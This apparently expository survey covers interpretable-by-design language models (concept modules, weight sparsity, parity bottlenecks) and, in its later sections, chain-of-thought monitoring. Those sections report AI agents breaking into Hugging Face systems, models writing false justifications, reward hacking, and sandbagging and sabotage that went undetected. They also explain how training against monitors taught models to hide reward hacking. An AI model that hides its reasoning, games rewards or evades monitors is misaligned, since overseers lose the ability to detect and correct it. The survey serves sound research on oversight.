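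Steering tests whether the named concepts affect the output. A language model rated 128-token passages from 0 to 2 on how strongly they expressed a chosen concept and on how well they read. After the main run, steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while naming and describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. Further training, which included practice at steering, raised the steering scores to 1.25 and 1.06. Their harmonic mean, which penalizes a low score on either measure, was then 1.15, about the same as the 1.16 for prompting after the main run. The named concepts clearly influence the text, but steering with them controls it no better than prompting does.

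### Tests by outsiders

Guide Labs has released Steerling-8B's weights, so other researchers can test the model. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares several interpretable models by suppressing or boosting groups of concepts and measuring the probability of related tokens. Steerling-8B showed the sharpest contrast between suppression and boosting, with suppression reducing that probability almost to zero. The models were not tested in quite the same way, because Steerling-8B received its boosts in early layers, while the others received theirs only through their concept activations. The comparison was also not wholly independent, since Madsen and colleagues thank Pietro Barbiero, who co-wrote the paper, for feedback on their report.

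A medical test went much worse. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling-8B 400 patient cases and checked whether it recognised the 144 that needed urgent attention. They then changed the activations of the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of hazard. On the physician-written cases, the best setting made the model catch 17 of the 85 hazards it had missed, but also miss 25 of the 47 it had caught. Changing random concepts made it catch 26 and miss 29. The difference was not statistically significant, so the test showed no benefit from choosing relevant concepts.

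Basu and colleagues conclude that the concepts contribute negligibly to the model's computation, because 99.92 percent of activations were below 0.01. But the finished model uses only the 32 strongest of its 33,732 named concepts for each token, and training pushes down the activation of every concept without a label. So nearly all activations should be close to zero even in a model that depends heavily on its concepts.

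The model was also poor at the task. It flagged 35 percent of the hazards and 30 percent of the harmless cases, which is hardly better than guessing, so it may have had little medical judgement for the concepts to reveal. The result is still discouraging for the prospect of correcting a model's errors by editing its topics. In the same study, an after-the-fact method that adds a direction computed from the model's hidden states was applied to an ordinary model from Alibaba. It corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and made only 4 of 65 correct answers wrong.

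No outside group appears to have repeated the scaling experiments, which would take far more than the released weights. In August 2026 *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) still described Steerling-8B as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. The evidence that such models become more interpretable with scale therefore comes from Guide Labs, which chose the measures and raised $9.3 million in seed funding to bring interpretable models to market. Much of the evidence against the company's stronger claims also comes from its own unusually detailed report, so there is little reason to suspect concealment, but the summaries are more optimistic than the results justify.

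### The projection to frontier scale

Madsen and colleagues base their case for a frontier-grade interpretable model on these scaling laws, and extend it to autonomous systems whose every action people can audit. The laws support this only if the trends continue far beyond the models tested. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, about 130 times as many as Steerling-8B used and 100,000 times as many as the largest ordinary model in the company's comparison.

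The projection that the module would make up less than 1 percent of a frontier model also assumes that the number of concepts stays the same. Madsen and colleagues want to expand the list to millions. In a network as wide as Steerling-8B, each named concept takes about 8,200 parameters, so a million would take 8.2 billion, as many as the whole model has now. Developers could compress the embeddings, as the company did for the unnamed concepts, but when it tested this in a smaller model, concept contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80.

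Unlike frontier models, Steerling-8B did not go through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results on whole tasks. Its independence loss nearly doubled after instruction training, which is a much milder change than reinforcement learning, so there is no good reason to assume that the other measures would hold up. Madsen and colleagues propose using reinforcement learning to reward a model for relying on particular concepts. This might help, or it might teach the model to express the same reasons through unnamed concepts.

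The penalty for a concept module may well stay low at frontier scale, because the module constrains little of the network. It explains only the last step of the computation, and as the network grows, more of the computation happens before that step. Forcing most of a network's weights to be zero, by contrast, constrains every layer and requires far more computing power.

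## Training networks with few connections

Researchers at OpenAI tried to make every layer of a language model readable by giving each neuron very few connections. If a neuron has five inputs instead of thousands, a person can check all five. Their paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describes small models that predict Python code. The models are transformers, the usual kind of language model, with attention and neurons in each layer. "Weight-sparse" means that most of their weights are exactly zero.

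### Setting weights to zero

Training runs as usual, except that after each update a program keeps only a set share of the entries in every weight matrix (the table of weights that links one list of numbers to the next). It keeps those largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. If the share is half, a matrix holding 0.9, −0.02, 0.4 and −0.7 becomes 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. Training starts with no limit on the number of nonzero weights and tightens the limit over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

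A developer can also make a network sparser by widening it without adding nonzero weights. Suppose a layer connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 neurons, and a tenth of its million possible weights are nonzero. Each neuron then has 100 connections. If the layer has ten times as many inputs and neurons but still only 100,000 nonzero weights, each neuron has 10 connections. The wider layer can compute everything the narrower one can, and it has far more ways to arrange its connections. Recording where the nonzero weights are takes about 470,000 bits in the narrow layer and 1.14 million in the wide one, so the positions alone can store more of what the network has learned.

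Reducing the number of nonzero weights in the OpenAI models, while keeping their total size fixed, made them easier to understand but worse at prediction. When the number of nonzero weights was fixed instead, larger models were both easier to understand and better at prediction.

### Finding the circuits

To measure how readable a model was, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must decide whether ".add" or "+=" should follow a variable name, based on whether an earlier line defined the variable as a set or a string. For each task, a separate program searches for the smallest set of the model's parts, called a circuit, that can still do it. The program freezes every other part at its average value over the training text, so those parts can't respond to the input. It minimizes the loss on the task plus a penalty for each part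 it keeps, until it has the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer.

The researchers measured the size of a circuit by counting its edges, the nonzero weights between the parts that remain. On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with the same loss on general text. When the researchers froze only the circuit, the model did much worse on the task.

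Their simplest circuit closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes (neurons and the individual numbers that the layers read, write and pass on) and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron's output is positive for either kind of opening quote, and another's is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote.

An attention head in a later layer copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It gives each earlier token a score, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, as a model turns logits into probabilities, and adds up the tokens' values, weighted by their shares. In this circuit, the first neuron determines the score and the second determines the value. If the opening quote has a score of 5 and the other 20 tokens have scores of 0, the quote's share is 148/168, or 88 percent, because e^5 is about 148. The head's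 output is therefore about 0.88 if the string began with a double quote and −0.88 if it began with a single quote, and the sign determines which closing quote gets the higher logit.

The four main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The researchers think someone could probably have understood the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

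### A circuit that predicted an error

The second circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The model first marks each opening bracket. One attention head then averages these marks over all the tokens so far to measure nesting depth, and another head compares the average with a cutoff.

An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. After 20 tokens, the average is 0.05 for a flat list with one opening bracket and 0.10 for a nested list with two, so a cutoff of 0.075 separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average is also 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat one.

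When the researchers tested this on the unpruned model, it did close long nested lists with a single bracket. They also correctly predicted that an unmatched opening bracket in a comment would make the model close a flat list with two brackets. Dense models of similar ability also made the long-list error. These results are good evidence that the explanation is faithful, because it predicted mistakes that nobody had seen and that a plausible story about "counting brackets" would not have suggested.

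These two circuits are favourable cases. The researchers chose three tasks to study by hand because their circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The six main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the description leaves out 59 other components with another 1,217 connections. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without starting from the task. The training text was also unusually simple, because OpenAI's models wrote it and part of it was especially repetitive code.

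### Whether pruning finds the real circuit

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits here too, though the advantage was slight on one of three tasks. But some of the circuits did not describe what the full model was doing.

Drori tested the pruning program on a nonsense task, in which the right next word is "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A model has no reason to have learned this, but the program still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The corresponding real task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. By choosing which few nodes to keep out of thousands, a pruning program can apparently build behaviour that the full model never had.

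A second test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one man and one woman. A circuit can get these right by using the first name, or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The two methods give different answers when both people have the same gender. In such sentences, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81 percent, so it must mostly have been using the first name. Many of the pruned circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero. Pruning runs that differed only in their random starting point produced circuits with opposite behaviour.

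Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori also froze unwanted nodes at zero instead of at their averages, which made the circuits smaller but may have made them less faithful. Still, the 16-fold figure depends on a similar pruning method, and Drori recommends rechecking it with a better one. This criticism applies less to the bracket circuit, because the full model made the errors predicted from that circuit.

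*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares circuits from dense models with circuits from models in which three quarters of the weights are zero. The models had about 416 million parameters and were trained to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. The sets of connections in the dense and sparse circuits overlapped very little, sometimes hardly more than chance. The sets of attention heads seemed to overlap a lot, but much of this came from a fixed rule for breaking ties between heads with equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. Low overlap doesn't prove that sparse and dense models work differently, because separately trained networks could use the same method in different places. But a circuit in a sparse model is weak evidence about a dense one unless someone tests the dense one directly.

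### The price

According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Much of the difference comes from the hardware. In the wide layer described above, a chip that treats the matrix as dense does 100 million multiplications to use 100,000 weights. Skipping the zeros would avoid the extra multiplications, but graphics processors are fast because they move large solid blocks of numbers at once. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks and only about 60 trillion on everything else. During training, the program also has to compute updates for the zero weights to find out which of them should become nonzero.

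The researchers think better software and training methods could greatly reduce the computation needed. But they argue that even a chip designed for sparse networks could not match the efficiency of dense ones, because it would need space for wiring that can carry any weight to any place. They conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match frontier models. If sparse models still needed 100 times as much computation at larger scales, matching a dense model that took 10^25 operations to train would take 10^27.

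Size is the other obstacle, because the researchers could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues still listed this as unsolved. Steerling-8B has more than 100 times as many parameters. Training on more text did not help, because it generally made the circuits larger even as it lowered the loss. In contrast, the explanations of Guide Labs' models improved with more computing power, by the company's own measures.

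Even the method's developers do not present it as a way to build products. One of them calls the cost "terrible" in the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, and describes having to train a special model as a downside they accept because it makes the circuits so clean.

### Bridges to ordinary models

Sparse models might help explain frontier models even if they can't replace them. The OpenAI researchers trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one and connected the two with a bridge before every attention step and every layer of neurons. Each bridge has two translators, one that converts the dense model's hidden state into the sparse model's form and one that converts it back.

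Training penalizes errors in translating between the two models. It also runs part of the computation in one model and the rest in the other, and penalizes any difference between the resulting predictions and the dense model's. A four-layer model has eight steps, each of which could run in either model, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible combinations. To save computing power, the researchers used only those that switch models once.

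They then tested whether a change to the sparse model had the same effect in the dense one. In a string that began with a double quote, they changed the sparse model's "quote type" number to its value for a single quote, translated the change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability for a closing single quote rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model treat a line beginning with "return" like one beginning with "while", had a weaker effect. Two edits to a four-layer model show only that the translation can work. The researchers suggest training a bridged model on a narrow but important kind of text, such as text involving deception, because that would take far fewer resources than covering everything a frontier model does.

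OpenAI names two ways around the compute demands of sparse training, which are extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models and making training more efficient. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, took the first approach by replacing each weight matrix of a finished model with the product of two sparse ones. When they did this throughout GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model, and then adjusted the remaining weights, the loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they had trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. Their method used 20.6 million tokens of text, while the sparse training used 2.9 billion, 140 times as many. However, only about 68 percent of the weights were zero in both cases, compared with 99.9 percent in OpenAI's sparsest models, and it is unclear whether the conversion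 would work with so little text at that level of sparsity.

### Describing single weights

The circuits explain a few chosen tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many of a sparse model's nonzero weights a person could understand, whatever the task. They set one weight to zero and recorded which predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule, as a small computer program, for when the weight matters.

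To test a rule, they restored the weight only in the places where the rule said it mattered:

recovery = 1 − (loss with partial restoration − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

They also restored the weight only in the places its rule did not cover, which should reverse almost none of the increase in loss if the rule is good. For example, removing one weight in OpenAI's sparse model raised the loss by 0.0004. The rule was that it matters at the words "import" and "from". Restoring it only at those words reversed the whole increase, and restoring it everywhere else reversed none of it. A weight passed if restoring it where its rule applied reversed at least 75 percent of the increase, restoring it only elsewhere reversed at most 25 percent, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

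The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed when the researchers tested the rules on the text used to write them, on one new sample of text, and on ten new samples with an allowance for chance.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
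| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an ICML workshop abstract of the same work, gives higher figures of 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. These figures correspond to the test on a single new sample. The stricter test is more informative because a rule can pass a single trial by luck, which evidently happened often in the dense models.

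Weights with a large effect on the loss were easier to describe. In the sparse models, 20 to 30 percent of these weights had a rule that held up on new text, compared with 0 to 3 percent in the dense models. The dense figure comes from a small sample because hardly any single weight in a dense model has a large effect. The gap fits the worry that an ordinary network's connections could remain unreadable even if its neurons are clear, though both dense models were tiny.

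Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable description. Some may have a clear role that the rules could not express, since nearly all the rules depended on only one or two neighbouring tokens. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. The percentages varied by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although they were always higher for sparse models.

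### Limiting activity instead of connections

An approach that takes less compute leaves the weights dense and allows only a few features or neurons to be active at once. Mack and colleagues put a layer of this kind, which they call a parity bottleneck, before every layer of neurons. The neurons receive information only through the few active features, so a person who looks at the list of active features can see every feature that influences the neurons.

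The usual way to build such a layer is to store a learned direction for each feature. In Mack and colleagues' model of 1.3 billion parameters, this would have raised the total to 4.5 billion and made each token take more than three times as long to process. They instead calculate each direction from the feature's own number, written in binary. Each entry of the direction is positive if certain digits contain an even number of ones, and negative if they contain an odd number. If the digits for one entry are the first and third, feature 101 gets a plus sign because it has two ones there, and feature 100 gets a minus sign because it has one. To avoid checking every feature, the program scores a first group, then checks only the features linked to the highest-scoring ones.

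Even with these savings, training takes an estimated 8 to 14 times as long as it does for an ordinary network. The 1.3-billion-parameter model took 1.22 times as long per token and needed 6.7 times as much text. For a model of about 200 million parameters, the factors were 1.47 and 9.4. Most of the extra time therefore comes from needing more text, which faster chips would not change.

Mack and colleagues compared their features with those that sparse autoencoders found in ordinary models. Changing a model's answer took fewer edits with the built-in features, and steering with them damaged the writing less. But the built-in features were harder to describe. A language model that used written descriptions to predict when features would be active scored 0.80 on them and 0.86 to 0.89 on the autoencoder features. People still have to name the features after training, and the layer doesn't simplify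 attention or the dense weights that connect the features to the neurons.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) applied the same idea directly to neurons. They released 35 five-layer models trained on simple children's stories. Their main model has 8,192 neurons in each layer, and at most 8 can be active for any token. They had a language model describe 100 neurons and then use the descriptions to pick out new texts that activate them. The language model was right 87 percent of the time for the sparse model and 61 percent for a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. A dense model with the same number of neurons scored 67 percent, so most of the improvement came from limiting how many neurons can be active.

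These models also had small circuits. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98 percent, and 11 neurons are enough to reproduce 95 percent of that probability. Across 15 other sentences, the median circuit had 12 neurons.

The true components of these models are known, so researchers can also use the models to test interpretability methods applied after training. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, with the right number of entries and the right number active at once. Even under these favorable conditions, its directions had an average similarity of only 0.47 to the neurons' real directions, where 1 is a perfect match. A method that learned to imitate the whole layer, not just rebuild its output, reached 0.71.

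Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the losses of all their models:

loss = 1.696 × width^−0.038 × active neurons^−0.015

Reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.03, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide cancels this increase. The researchers take this as a sign that large interpretable models need not predict worse. But the dense model that matched their main model's loss had only an eighth as many neurons per layer, so sparsity required a larger increase in width than the formula suggests. The formula also comes from very small models trained only on children's stories.

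### Compared with concept modules

| Approach | What a person can follow | Training compute for similar ability | Largest model so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept module | How concepts add up to the output | Slightly higher in small runs | 8 billion parameters |
| Parity bottleneck | Which features reach the neurons | 8 to 14 times | 1.3 billion parameters |
| Weight sparsity | Each step of a circuit | 100 to 1,000 times | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |

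So far, methods that make more of a network's computation readable have caused a greater loss of efficiency. Three methods from different teams are too few to establish a general rule, and parity bottlenecks suggest that better engineering can reduce the loss. But this pattern would be expected if superposition helps networks use their weights well, because concept modules leave nearly all superposition in place and weight sparsity removes most of it.

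Which method is worth its drawbacks depends on the question. A concept module may be enough for the loan question but not for multiplying 17 × 23. Only weight sparsity aims to show every step of a calculation, and none of OpenAI's 20 tasks is nearly as hard as that multiplication. The researchers admit that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Training a sparse model capable enough to find out would currently cost too much.

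## Training models to state their reasons

Frontier models already write out many steps of a complex task in ordinary language, without any restriction on the models' connections. The working a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. Asked for 17 × 23, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 3 is 51, which makes 391. If this working describes how the model reached its answer, it gives an explanation that no concept on Guide Labs' list could.

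### Why models write out their working

The chain of thought arose because it improves performance. A network with 32 layers can do at most 32 layers' worth of sequential steps before it chooses a token. If a problem takes 100 steps that each depend on the one before, the model has to write down intermediate results, because only the token it has written goes back to the first layer. Developers then strengthen the habit with reinforcement learning, because rewarding correct final answers also makes the working that leads to them more common. The working is mostly in a human language because the model first learned to write by predicting human text.

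Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models become more capable when they write out their reasoning, and that doing so also moves more of the relevant computation into language. In this case, developers gained readability and capability together, which is a good counterexample to the claim that greater capability always makes models more opaque. However, the gain in readability covers only the part of the computation that appears in the text.

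A model's chain of thought has practical value. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since said that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the break-in if it had been running.

Korbak and colleagues warned that the arrangement may be fragile. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) summarizes their view that it is fortunate rather than inevitable, and lists ways it could be lost. Developers may penalize what the reasoning text contains, or grade it by accident. They may adopt architectures that reason without text. Even if they reward only the final answer, training can change the reasoning too, because the same weights produce both.

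### How the text can mislead

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which readable working can misrepresent the computation behind an answer.

A model may settle on an answer immediately and then write reasons for it. To test for this, researchers add a hint to an exam question, such as a note that the answer is C. If the model chooses C only when the hint is there, a faithful explanation would mention the hint. Anthropic researchers ran this test in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

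The hint test may be too strict. Exame also describes work by Zaman and Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the steps a model writes even when those steps don't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

Or the model may need the extra tokens as room to compute, even though their words have little to do with the computation. Researchers can change 340 to 350 in the working and see whether the answer changes from 391 to 401. If it stays at 391, either the model corrected the error or it never relied on the written number, so a single trial is weak evidence.

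Finally, the choice or order of words could carry information that an ordinary reader would miss. If rewording the text without changing its meaning makes the model's answers worse, the model was relying partly on the exact wording.

A model's written working can be untrustworthy even when the model can't reach the answer without it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes such failures in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. So the 100-step argument shows that something passes through the words, but not that a reader will understand it. The text can also drift away from normal language. When OpenAI published examples of its agents' misbehaviour, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the original working.

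Faithful text and useful text are different, and *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) calls for evidence of each. A model could record every step accurately in a shorthand that nobody else can follow. Another model could give a false motive for deleting a file but still mention the deletion, which might be all a supervisor needs.

### What a monitor can detect

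The first reader of a chain of thought is usually another AI model, called a monitor, that looks for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor can identify particular aspects of what a model does, such as whether it will cause harm. This is a narrower goal than interpretability, because a monitor can detect cheating without identifying why the model cheated.

OpenAI's researchers measured monitorability in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), using 13 evaluations across 24 environments and GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. In some of the tests, they changed something in the model's input, checked whether its behaviour changed, and asked whether the monitor could tell this from the text. Their score is

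monitorability = share of bad cases flagged × share of harmless cases cleared

A monitor that flags 80 percent of the bad cases and clears 90 percent of the harmless ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and so does one that flags nothing, even if nearly all the cases are harmless. A monitor that ignores the text and flags a random share p of cases scores p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

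Monitors that read a model's written reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only its actions and outputs, and scores tended to rise with the length of the reasoning. The researchers found that a smaller model that thinks for longer can be as capable as a larger one that thinks briefly, and easier to monitor, though it uses more computing power per answer. This extra computing power is an interpretability penalty, but developers can choose how much to accept each time they run a model.

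In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, OpenAI also tested whether models can control how they write their reasoning when asked. It gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lowercase. No model complied more than 15.4 percent of the time, and one complied 0.1 percent of the time. Models often remarked in their reasoning that they were failing to follow the instruction, but kept failing. OpenAI found this reassuring, since a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning probably can't keep a plan out of it either. It also said that it did not understand why the scores were low or know whether they would stay low.

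### The decline in 2026

They rose within six months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. On working of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Astra's system card, the safety report released with it, describes its monitorability as "significantly lower" than Sol's at most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

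OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its working. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected too. In most of these tests, people asked for evasion. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. In a simulation of 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the flags come partly from monitoring, so a lower count is less reassuring for a model that is harder to monitor.

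Other developers report smaller changes. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind's assessment that Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though its working is still legible and informative. Google DeepMind also found that Argon controls its working no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, allowing for length. That is not very reassuring if Gemini 3.1 Pro has more such control than any current model, as Cheng (2026) claims in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic reported slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier version. In its audits, Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful working, but less in more powerful models.

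In one recent test, a monitor did worse when it could read a model's chain of thought. Exame reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of simulated violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51 percent when it also saw the full chain of thought. Nobody has published the number of records or an explanation. A plausible explanation is that the chain of thought contained persuasive excuses, and that models from the same family are misled by the same excuses. In December the institute concluded more generally, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

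### Reasoning without text

The change in Astra may come partly from its architecture. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a modification that lets OpenAI's models compute for longer before each token. Press reports call it a looped transformer, a network that runs the same layers several times for every token, but OpenAI has not fully confirmed this. A 32-layer network that loops four times can do 128 steps in sequence before writing anything, so it would not have to write out any working for the 100-step problem.

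*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* tested this idea on two small open models, of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, with four, six and eight loops. Monitors that read only the models' written reasoning scored lower as loops increased on logic, science and engineering questions when researchers asked the models to conceal something. Their scores stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks. Looping therefore seems to weaken monitoring on some problems but not eliminate it, at least in models of this size.

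Some research models reason in lists of numbers instead of language. Davies and Bearman write that nobody has confirmed such a design in a frontier model. But the line between models that reason in words and models that don't is already blurred. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks Astra can complete with no chain of thought "is greatly expanded", and Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks consisted only of commands to software tools, with no written reasoning.

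Architecture is only part of the explanation. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tested how well models reason without writing out their reasoning and how well they control the text they write. Models that were better at predicting ordinary text before further training also reasoned better without a chain of thought, and some architectural changes improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

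The effect of reinforcement learning is less clear than that forecast suggests. In OpenAI's March study, one open model's control over its written reasoning fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that monitorability can emerge by itself when the rewards come from answers a program can check. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* found that monitorability declines when the reward fails to match what the developers want. The effect probably depends on whether the model could openly describe the easiest way to earn the reward.

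The link with prediction loss is more troubling for anyone who hopes to keep monitoring models' reasoning, because developers seek lower loss at every scale, and here it lets more of the reasoning happen out of sight. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, conceded the same point in December, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. Kaplan still expects monitors to catch specific misbehaviour, such as tampering with a test, if developers strengthen the monitors as the models grow.

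### What the developers have undertaken

OpenAI has made the most specific promise. In March it restated its "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimization pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier models, which means it may train a model on its answers and actions but will not reward or penalize the reasoning itself. It also began publishing scores for monitorability and control with each frontier release, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. In September it called preserving monitorability "a core goal" of its research. By November it was evaluating monitorability during training as well as before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

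In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some chains of thought, and concluded that the effects were probably small. Redwood Research judged in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern that the incident would otherwise have added.

The commitments Davies and Bearman quote from the other two companies are about access. Google DeepMind may let outside assessors read a model's raw reasoning when a specific safety question calls for it, and Anthropic would "generally seek" to tell them about a model's architecture if it is highly relevant to a risk. Ordinary users may see less. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models show them only summaries of the reasoning.

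None of these statements requires a company to withhold a model that monitors cannot read well. OpenAI disclosed the decline but still released Astra, and Davies and Bearman infer that reputational pressure alone may be too weak. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the company's chief scientist and co-authors had asked developers in the 2025 paper to report such changes, which OpenAI did.

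OpenAI's approach also fits poorly with the idea of training interpretability like any other capability. The company measures monitorability alongside performance but deliberately keeps it out of the training objective.

### When a measure becomes a target

The reason is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can become unreliable once it is used as a target. Suppose a model earns 1 point whenever its program passes some tests. Cheating always passes, and honest work passes 40 percent of the time. A monitor then deducts 0.8 points whenever the model's written reasoning mentions cheating. Cheating openly now earns 0.2 points, honest work earns 0.4 on average, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1, so the penalty mainly discourages the model from admitting that it cheats.

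Training against a monitor has led real models to hide their reasoning while they continued to misbehave. Cheng quotes the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, in which Google DeepMind analysed a small training run, not used for any product, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task properly, rose by 26 percent in the solutions, while words associated with it became 61 percent rarer in the reasoning. Over the run, the share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

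If the number of hacks rose in step with the signs of them, from 100 to 126, the model would have openly mentioned about 89 at the start and 80 at the end. A developer who counted only those mentions would have thought hacking was declining when it had grown by about a quarter. In a comparable run without the pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the drop.

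### Training explanation as a skill

Goodhart's law does not rule out training for readability, but the training has to make it hard to score well without being readable. OpenAI's Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a strong model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems, and a much weaker model, the verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct. The prover earned its reward by convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in some runs and wrong ones in others. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the attempts to fool it and repeated the cycle.

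Over the rounds, people working under a time limit became better at judging the helpful solutions, although the training had used no human judgements of readability. They also became worse at spotting errors in the deceptive ones. Training only for correct answers had made solutions harder for people to check. The games reversed this, but they improved the prover's accuracy less than training for correctness alone did. Retraining the verifier keeps the measure useful, because each trick that works on one verifier becomes a training example for the next. The method depends on knowing the right answers, which are available for school mathematics but not for most of the questions for which people need explanations.

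A solution can also be checkable without describing how the model found it, just as a mathematician may discover a result by guesswork and then publish a tidy proof. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked a model three kinds of question about its own computation: what a direction in its hidden state represents, how its output would change if someone replaced part of that state, and whether a certain part of the input affected its answer.

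An experiment gives the correct answer to each question. For the question about the input, the researchers remove the words and rerun the model. Suppose a prompt contains a hint, and the model answers C but says it would have answered B without the hint. The statement is correct if the rerun gives B and wrong otherwise. Madsen and colleagues apply the same test of faithfulness to concepts, but here the explanation is a sentence.

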